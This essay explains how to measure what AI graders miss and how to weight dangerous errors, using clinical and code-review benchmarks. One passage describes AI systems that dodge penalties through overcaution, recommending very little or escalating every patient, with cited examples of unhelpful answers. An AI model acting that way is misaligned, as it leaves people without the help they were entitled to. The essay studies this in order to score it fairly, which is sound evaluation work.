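Giving an AI grader a safety role may add little by itself. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four open-weight models grade treatment plans for 16 invented diabetes patients. In one version of the prompt, a separate safety judge could override the average with a low mark. Changing the prompt version moved average scores by only about a tenth of a point, whereas giving the graders a rubric written for the particular patient lowered them by 8 to 50 points, depending on the question.

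This result fits the earlier finding that graders do better with the relevant facts than with only a general instruction to be careful. But it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans the safety judge caught, and a veto that rarely applies will hardly change an average even if it is always right.

The main weakness of a separate review by a specialist is that it can leave out the part that matters, as the review of the Florida bridge did. An expert in electrical safety, for example, may be unable to assess the controller's software. Reviewers should therefore record which hazards they checked as well as which they found.

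### Two systems and three dangerous deliverables

Suppose system A averages 90 points over 100 deliverables and system B averages 85. A hazard review then finds three dangerous deliverables from A, each of which had scored 90, and none from B.

Giving the three a score of zero removes 270 points from A's total of 9,000. Its average falls to 87.3, so A still wins. To put B ahead, the penalty *P* for each dangerous deliverable has to satisfy

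$$P>\frac{\bar A-\bar B}{d}=\frac{90-85}{0.03}\approx 167$$

where $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the original averages and *d* is the share of A's deliverables that are dangerous. Each of the three would have to score below −76 on a scale that normally ends at zero.

The rarer A's dangerous deliverables are, the larger the penalty for each one must be to reverse this ranking. If only one in a thousand were dangerous, the penalty would have to exceed 5,000 points. Giving dangerous deliverables a score of zero can reverse the ranking only if they make up more than about 5.6% of A's work, a rate that would be a much more serious problem for a professional service than its ranking.

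An evaluator could choose a penalty of 200 points to rank B above A, but the resulting average of 84 for A would be hard to interpret. It's clearer to publish the two results separately: A averages 90 with 3% found dangerous, and B averages 85 with none found. A hospital might reject A, while someone who wants ideas for a first draft might still prefer it.

In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) show why a separate rate is useful. They used AI models to turn specialists' cancer treatment recommendations into plain German for patients. Seven oncologists reviewed 50 of the documents and marked errors, including omissions, as minor, major or critical. Errors that could harm the patient counted as critical, and a single critical error made a document unacceptable for clinical use.

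Adding expert-written examples to the prompt improved most of the automatic scores, which measured qualities such as similarity to an expert's text. But the number of documents with a critical error rose from 5 of 25 to 10 of 25. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the examples may not have caused it. Still, a team that looked only at the automatic scores would have chosen the new prompt without knowing that it might be more dangerous.

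The main weakness of a separate rate is that it rests on few cases. If A and B were equally dangerous and three dangerous deliverables turned up among their 200, all three would come from the same system about one time in four. B's clean record also doesn't show that B is safe. The number of clean samples needed to show that depends on the detection rate.

### Disagreement about severity

Experts won't always agree on which errors are severe. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues report that the doctors' ratings were concordant for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. But they count ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as concordant with each other, and on their scale those can mean anything from mild to severe harm if a doctor omits the action. The figure was 84% when counting only ratings that were identical or had one doctor a single point away.

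One evaluation counts an error as severe only if all three raters do. If one disagrees, the error becomes moderate and its weight drops from 24 to 8. This protects a system from one harsh rater but underestimates the rate of severe errors. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of recognising a severe error as severe, all three will do so only 51% of the time.

Experts can also disagree about whether a deliverable meets a criterion. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, four planners graded the same sample of briefs. Their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. With agreement that low, the choice of grader could easily determine whether a brief fails a veto criterion. Criteria as specific as those in the heating controller's hazard analysis should leave less room for disagreement.

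### Vetoes and false alarms

A false alarm on an ordinary criterion costs a few points, but on a veto criterion it costs everything. The risk also grows with the number of vetoes. If a grader wrongly fails each of five veto criteria 5% of the time, independently, the share of sound deliverables that score zero is

$$1-(1-0.05)^5\approx 23\%$$

Suppose 3 of 100 deliverables are dangerous and the grader vetoes most of them by scoring them zero. If it also vetoes about 22 of the 97 sound ones, roughly nine in ten vetoes will be wrong.

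A second expert can remove false alarms by checking each veto, which in this example means reading about 25 deliverables instead of 100. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) uses a similar check. Experts score each report from 0 to 3 on several dimensions, and any 0 rejects the report. Second reviewers raise a 0 to a 1 if the first expert's written reason describes a lesser fault, but they are supposed to uphold it for fabricated data or fundamental mathematical errors. Checking only vetoed work doesn't catch dangerous work that the first expert passed.

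Heavy penalties cause the same problem when the answer key is wrong. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tests whether models recognise which invented patients need more than routine care. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 for escalating a harmless one. When the developers audited an earlier version, they agreed with 89 of 156 penalties for missed cases (57%). For one strong model, GPT-5.6 Terra, they agreed with one of nine. A strong system makes few real mistakes, so errors in the key account for a larger share of its penalties.

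The developers rewrote the rules and set aside cases where the right answer was unclear. On new cases, they agreed with 84% of the penalties. The reference answers for that check came from two AI reviewers that are also among the ranked models, so doctors still need to confirm the improvement.

In the audit, 27% of model answers to the cases set aside were unsafe, compared with 15% of answers to the cases that remained. An evaluator who removes every disputed case to avoid unfair vetoes may therefore also remove many of the unsafe answers.

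### Do severe penalties reward caution?

A system can avoid penalties for wrong statements by saying very little, or by sending every patient to hospital. Whether this improves its overall score depends on what else the evaluation counts.

NOHARM counts omissions as errors, so a model can't score well just by recommending very little. The first version also measured "restraint", the tendency to avoid recommendations of doubtful value. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest restraint of the individual models, but it recommended every highly appropriate action in only 28% of cases, the lowest share of any model. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. Prompting GPT-5 to be less restrained improved its safety score, but the same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe.

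*IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions separately, on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is the worst. On one question about reducing the harm from a risky activity, GPT-5.2 scored 4, while four of the other five models scored 1. An evaluation that penalised only dangerous statements could have given the least helpful answer the best mark.

MedSafe-Dx discourages overcaution by setting its zero point at the score of a policy that escalates everyone. These are some of the results from 900 cases:

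| System | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases escalated | Serious cases escalated for the wrong reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% | 5.3% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% | 13.6% | 60.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.0% | 26.1% | 10.9% | 58.7 |
| Escalate everyone | 0% | 100% | 74.4% | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Kimi K3 have nearly the same score, but Kimi K3 misses two and a half times as many serious cases. Because of where the zero point is set, a simple statistical program that missed 21.7% of serious cases also scored 12.8, above the policy that missed none, since the program never escalated a harmless case.

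### Whose values set the weights?

The order of GPT-5.2 and Kimi K3 depends on the cost of a missed case. Escalating for the wrong reason costs 1 point, as does escalating a harmless case, and the score gives serious and harmless cases equal weight. If a miss costs *w* points, the two systems tie when

$$2.0w+13.6+40.4=5.0w+10.9+26.1$$

which gives *w* ≈ 5.7. At the actual cost of 7, GPT-5.2 is ahead. At 5, Kimi K3 would be. (The uncertainty in the two scores is larger than the gap between them, so the data don't establish a firm order in either case.)

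No experiment can decide whether a missed case is as bad as five needless escalations or seven. The answer depends on what an escalation costs, how many specialists are available, and how much the people involved fear each outcome. Cortico Health Technologies took its 7:1 ratio from triage guidelines that tolerate about 5% under-treatment of serious cases and 35% over-treatment, and it calls the ratio provisional. NOHARM's weights reflect values even less. Wu and colleagues tried a range of weights and chose the lowest at which small changes hardly altered the ranking. This makes the ranking stable, but it doesn't mean that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones.

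An unweighted average is also a value judgement, because it counts a fatal dose and a misspelt heading as equally bad. Nearly everyone would reject that weighting, even if they couldn't agree on a better one. An evaluator can at least publish the number of errors at each level of severity, so a hospital or engineering firm can apply its own weights and see whether the ranking changes.

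## How can evaluators estimate the errors nobody found?

A count of dangerous errors includes only those that somebody found, however the evaluator weights them. Four statistical methods use what graders found to estimate, or at least bound, how many errors they missed. Each method depends on an assumption that evaluators can't confirm from the grades, so they also have to check some deliverables in ways other than reading them.

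### Planting known errors

Suppose an evaluator plants 30 errors in a set of deliverables and the graders find 12 of them, a detection rate of 40%. The graders also find eight natural errors, meaning errors the AI system made itself. If they notice natural errors as often as planted ones, those eight are 40% of the total:

$$\text{natural errors}=\frac{8}{12/30}=20$$

That leaves 12 natural errors that nobody found. The estimate is rough, because 12 catches out of 30 are compatible with a true detection rate from 23% to 59%, which would mean about 14 to 35 natural errors in total. The estimate also assumes that the eight are all real errors, and each false alarm among them adds 2.5 to the total.

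The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* found 60% of planted mistakes. It also reviewed 60 published papers, and people confirmed 263 natural mistakes among those it reported. If it finds natural mistakes as often as planted ones, the papers contain about 438 mistakes, and it missed about 175 of them.

A single detection rate can mislead if some types of error are harder to find. Suppose the 12 catches were 10 of 15 wrong statements and 2 of 15 omissions, and the eight natural errors were six wrong statements and two omissions. Dividing each type's count by its own detection rate gives 9 wrong statements and 15 omissions, or 24 errors instead of 20. Litvak proposes this kind of scaling for errors in scientific papers, so each error of a type caught 10% of the time would count as ten. The method can't estimate a type that nobody ever catches, because its detection rate is zero.

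### Comparing two graders' lists

Evaluators can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any of their own, with a method from ecology called *capture–recapture*. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to 1896, when Petersen used it to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord.

Suppose one grader finds 12 errors and another, working separately, finds 10, with 6 in common. The second grader found half of the first grader's errors, which suggests that he or she finds about half of all errors. The second grader's ten are then half of the total:

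$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are how many errors each grader found, and $m$ is how many both found. Together they found 16 different errors, so four remain. With small counts, statisticians often use Chapman's version, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1)-1$, which gives 19.4 here and still works if the graders found no errors in common.

The method assumes that the graders' misses are independent and that all errors are about equally easy to find. If the work contained 30 errors, but ten could be found only by opening a datasheet that neither grader opened, the graders could still produce the same two lists as before. The estimate would still be 20, but 14 errors would remain unfound instead of four.

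AI graders often miss the same errors. In the earlier example of two AI graders with correlated misses, each grader finds 60 of 100 errors, and together they find about 75. The formula would estimate a total of about 79, so the evaluator would expect four or five unfound errors when there are about 25.

Running one model twice is even worse. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), three models each judged pieces of chip-design code five times, and 93–94% of the pieces got the same verdict every time. Two such runs would overlap almost completely, so the formula would put the number of missed errors near zero.

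Poor matching pushes the estimate the other way. If the evaluator doesn't realise that differently worded comments describe the same error, *m* might fall from 6 to 4, and the estimate would rise to 30. Ecologists have the same problem when they misread a genetic sample, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). The mistake creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again. A false alarm that only one grader raises also increases the estimate.

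*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports counts from two people who independently read 80 conversations with a real AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One flagged 15 conversations as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. The formula estimates about 17 defective conversations in total, only one more than the 16 they found. That is reassuring only if the two readers didn't tend to miss the same kinds of defects, and these counts can't show whether they did.

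Software inspectors have used capture–recapture for decades, but Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that the method fails in that setting when inspectors' findings depend on one another. Theodoro also cites an attempt to use it with AI judges, which produced uncertainty ranges too wide to improve on a simple count. Once an evaluator has removed false alarms and carefully matched the errors across lists, the result is best treated as a minimum.

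### Correcting an observed rate

If graders flag 2% of deliverables as dangerous, catch 40% of dangerous ones and never raise a false alarm, the true rate is 2%/40%, or 5%. The general formula has to allow for sound work that they flag by mistake. Let *p* be the share flagged, *D* the detection rate, *F* the false alarm rate and $\pi$ the true share of dangerous deliverables. The flagged ones are a mixture of both kinds:

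$$p=D\pi+F(1-\pi)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi=\frac{p-F}{D-F}$$

Even a few false alarms can change the estimate a lot when dangerous work is rare. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the estimate falls from 5% to 2.6%. At 2% it falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for all the flags. It's hard to measure *F* precisely enough to rely on the subtraction, so it's better to have a second expert check every flag and discard the false ones. *F* is then close to zero, and the evaluator can divide the remaining flag rate by the detection rate.

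Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and several recent papers apply it to AI graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates from human-labelled items, then adds a confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader barely separates good work from bad. If a grader flags 40% of dangerous deliverables and 35% of sound ones, a one-point change in the overall share flagged moves the estimate by 20 points.

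The correction also assumes that the detection rate is the same in the new work as in the test. Kim and colleagues had to assume this when they used rates from 164 labelled pairs of criticisms to correct an AI model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The assumption can easily fail when an evaluator moves to a better AI system. In medicine, for example, rubrics were more likely to detect errors planted in a weak model's answers.

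No correction can fix the results of a grader that flags nothing. The ordering agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people reading them confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues found that the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. An AI judge often described quality problems in its notes, but the gate didn't use those notes.

### What a clean sample shows

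Suppose specialists fully check *n* deliverables, chosen at random, and find no dangerous errors. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-q)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time is the upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

In the earlier comparison of two systems, A had three dangerous deliverables out of 100 and B had none. B's result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, the rate observed for A.

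This limit holds only if the checkers miss nothing. If they catch 40% of dangerous errors, the limit becomes 3/(0.4*n), so B's true rate could be as high as 7.5%. To show that fewer than 1% of deliverables are dangerous, an evaluator needs about 300 clean ones if the checkers catch every dangerous error, and about 750 if they catch 40%. If the checkers can't detect a certain hazard at all, no number of clean samples can put a limit on how common it is.

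The deliverables also have to be independent of each other. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI model wrote 140 short financial briefs without error, which gives an upper limit of 2.1% on its error rate. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, and Lijo acknowledges that counting them as independent is generous. If the briefs from each set were either all right or all wrong, there would be only 20 independent tests, and the limit would be about 14%.

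### Are planted errors too easy to find?

If graders find planted errors more easily than natural ones, a detection rate based on planted errors will be too high, and the estimate of unfound errors will be too low. Lijo planned to test this, but the model that wrote the briefs made no natural errors to compare with. Lijo cites Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, as evidence that planted errors can inflate detection rates.

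Kumar and colleagues had five AI models review 100 small code changes with planted bugs and 50 real changes from open-source projects. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of bugs it found with the share of its reports that were right. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes.

That gap is too large to attribute to planting alone. The planted bugs were in changes with a median of five lines and a maximum of 40, while the real changes had a median of 117 lines, so length could explain much of the difference. The automatically generated answer key for the real changes also counted every line that a repair had removed or altered as the location of a bug, though some of those lines were probably just tidied up. The real samples were also bug fixes, so the models may have been reviewing code in which the bug was already gone.

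Mahmud made a much fairer comparison. Twelve AI models each reviewed 42 chip designs, once with a real bug made by an AI code generator and once with a planted bug. In 504 reviews of each kind, the models missed the real bug 28 times (a 94% detection rate) and the planted bug 9 times (98%). An evaluator who relied on the planted bugs would have expected only about a third of the misses that occurred with real ones. Mahmud suggests that the real bugs were harder to find because they came in code generated to look right, whereas planting a bug changes one visible detail.

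*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap in a system that turns questions into database queries. The system's checks blocked 70–100% of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. Even the 70–100% figure overstates how well the checks detect errors, because they also blocked a third to two fifths of the correct answers.

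Planted errors can still be useful for comparing graders. In *DataTrace* (2026), models ranked in the same order on planted faults as on faults from real data systems, even though nearly all the real faults were logic mistakes that caused no error message, unlike many of the planted ones. Carefully imitating real errors may also narrow the gap between planted and real ones. For *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025), researchers used a model to generate realistic errors in data tables, and three detection programs scored about as well on these as on real errors. Nobody seems to have run a matched comparison like Mahmud's with expert graders.

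### People miss more of what is rare

Planting many errors can also make graders look better than they are, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 simulation of baggage screening by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

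Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in normal work, when they thought patients were waiting for results.

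In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined results from 29 publications. They found that people miss rare targets more often because they demand more evidence before reporting one, not because they get worse at telling targets from harmless items. Professional searchers showed no measurable advantage over novices. The effect was larger when people were told after each decision whether they had been right, feedback that graders of AI work seldom get. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a sign that some weak results may have gone unpublished. All the studies involved searching images, so the effect could be different for someone reading a contract or a schematic.

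If the radiologists' figures applied to graders, they would detect 88% of errors in a test where half the deliverables were faulty, but 70% in ordinary grading. If graders then found seven natural errors in ordinary grading, evaluators using the test's detection rate would estimate that one error remained unfound, when the right estimate would be three.

A sparser test avoids this, but even a few planted errors can change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) planted known targets throughout a search task, and the students doing it found more of the other rare targets. They improved mainly on targets that resembled the planted ones. So graders who often see planted dosing errors might get better at catching wrong doses but not at catching omitted warnings. Airport security uses a similar technique to train and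 monitor staff, with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

Planting many errors in one deliverable can have the opposite effect on AI graders. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of vulnerabilities in C files containing one, but only 39% in files containing nine. The models tested tended to stop after listing a few. An evaluator who plants nine errors in each deliverable could therefore overestimate the experts' detection rate and underestimate the AI grader's. Planting one error per deliverable avoids underestimating the AI grader, and Zubeldia and colleagues spread their errors over several copies of each paper for a similar reason.

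### Checks that go deeper than reading

To measure detection of natural errors, an evaluator needs a *reference standard*, a check good enough to treat as the truth. For dangerous errors, this usually means using or recalculating the work:

| Deliverable | Deeper check | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heating controller | Build it, swap live and neutral at the outlet, and measure the voltage on the probe socket | Faults that appear only after a part fails |
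| Invoice download function | Request the payroll file and another customer's invoice | Attacks that nobody tries |
| Roof beam | Work out the loads again from the site and the client's needs, then recalculate the beam and its connections | Loads that nobody mentions, such as a tank added later |
| Discharge plan | Compare each line with the full chart, and follow the patient after correcting any errors found | Mistakes that do no harm this time |

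Building the controller and switching it on wouldn't be enough to expose the error, because the dangerous version works. To design a deeper check, evaluators need to have a hazard in mind, just as they do when they write a rubric.

Following outcomes can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. In Norway, radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 1,225 women after a later screening detected cancer. According to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, 22% of the earlier scans had obvious signs that the first readers had missed, and another 32% had minor signs. But the radiologists knew that each woman had cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see. Evans and colleagues report that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, partly depending on whether the second reader knows the outcome. Evaluators also can't release a dangerous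 deliverable to find out whether it harms people.

Reference standards contain errors too. Mahmud used simulation to decide which chip designs had bugs, then found that six "buggy" designs were sound and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six accounted for half the apparent misses in the original set of 120. A reference standard can also favour one competitor. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a security company, scores AI models against the findings of the company's own scanner, so the scanner automatically gets 100%.

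Evaluators should choose deliverables for deeper checks at random and include ones that graders passed. If graders pass 970 of 1,000 deliverables, and deeper checks on a random 100 of the 970 find three with dangerous errors, about 29 of the 970 probably contain dangerous errors.

### A protocol for measuring graders

An evaluator can add a test of detection to an evaluation that is already under way, whose ordinary deliverables then keep the planted errors rare. A test on the scale of GDPval, with 1,980 gradings per model, might look like this:

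| Part of the test | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI deliverables | 660, with three graders each | Natural errors, and comparison of graders' lists |
| Deliverables with a severe wrong statement | 50, with one grader each | Detection of severe errors of commission |
| Deliverables with a severe omission | 50, with one grader each | Detection of severe errors of omission |
| Deliverables with a moderate error | 50, with one grader each | Detection at lower severity |
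| Deeper checks on ordinary deliverables | 300 of the 660, chosen at random | Natural errors that graders missed, and false alarms |

With a sample of 100 severe errors, the estimated detection rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, or about 14 for each group of 50. The 150 extra gradings would take up to 270 hours at GDPval's average of 109 minutes each. The 300 deeper checks would cost more, about $108,000 at GDPval's estimate of $361 per task, if each takes as much work as doing the task. An evaluator with a third of that budget could check 100, but finding no errors would then only show that the error rate is below 3%.

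**Planted errors.** Each altered deliverable gets one error. Where possible, it should be an error that an AI system made in similar work and that specialists found and corrected. Specialists can write the other errors from a hazard analysis. Someone who isn't a grader then checks that the error is real and that the edit doesn't stand out. About 7% of the gradings involve a planted error. Dangerous errors are probably less common than that in unaltered work, so the measured detection rate may be somewhat too high.

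A panel rates the severity of each planted error before grading starts, and rates natural errors without knowing whether graders caught them. It should separately record how visible each error is, so that a hard-to-see error doesn't count as minor.

In a blinded test, graders agree in advance that some work may contain planted errors, but they don't learn how many there are, which deliverables have them or how they did until the test is over. The specialists doing the deeper checks don't see the grades. Nobody tells graders how reliable the AI system is. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%, and let none through when given the true rate. Altered deliverables need a hidden label so that nobody uses them by mistake.

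An error counts as caught only if the grader identifies it, since a low mark or a vague complaint could have another cause. In Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%.

To catch false alarms, a second expert checks every report of a dangerous error. Evaluators treat deliverables that pass the deeper checks as sound and use them to calculate the false alarm rate, which they should publish next to the detection rate. Verdicts from the same grader or on the same task tend to be correlated, as repeated runs were in Kwon's test, so the margins of error should allow for this.

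Suppose graders catch 40 of the 100 severe planted errors, and second experts confirm a severe natural error in 2% of the ordinary gradings. Dividing 2% by the 40% detection rate gives a corrected rate of 5%. Uncertainty in the detection rate alone puts the range at about 4% to 6.6%. The deeper checks should then find about 15 dangerous deliverables among the 300 checked. If they find 30, the true rate is closer to 10%, and graders catch only about 20% of natural errors, half the rate for planted ones.
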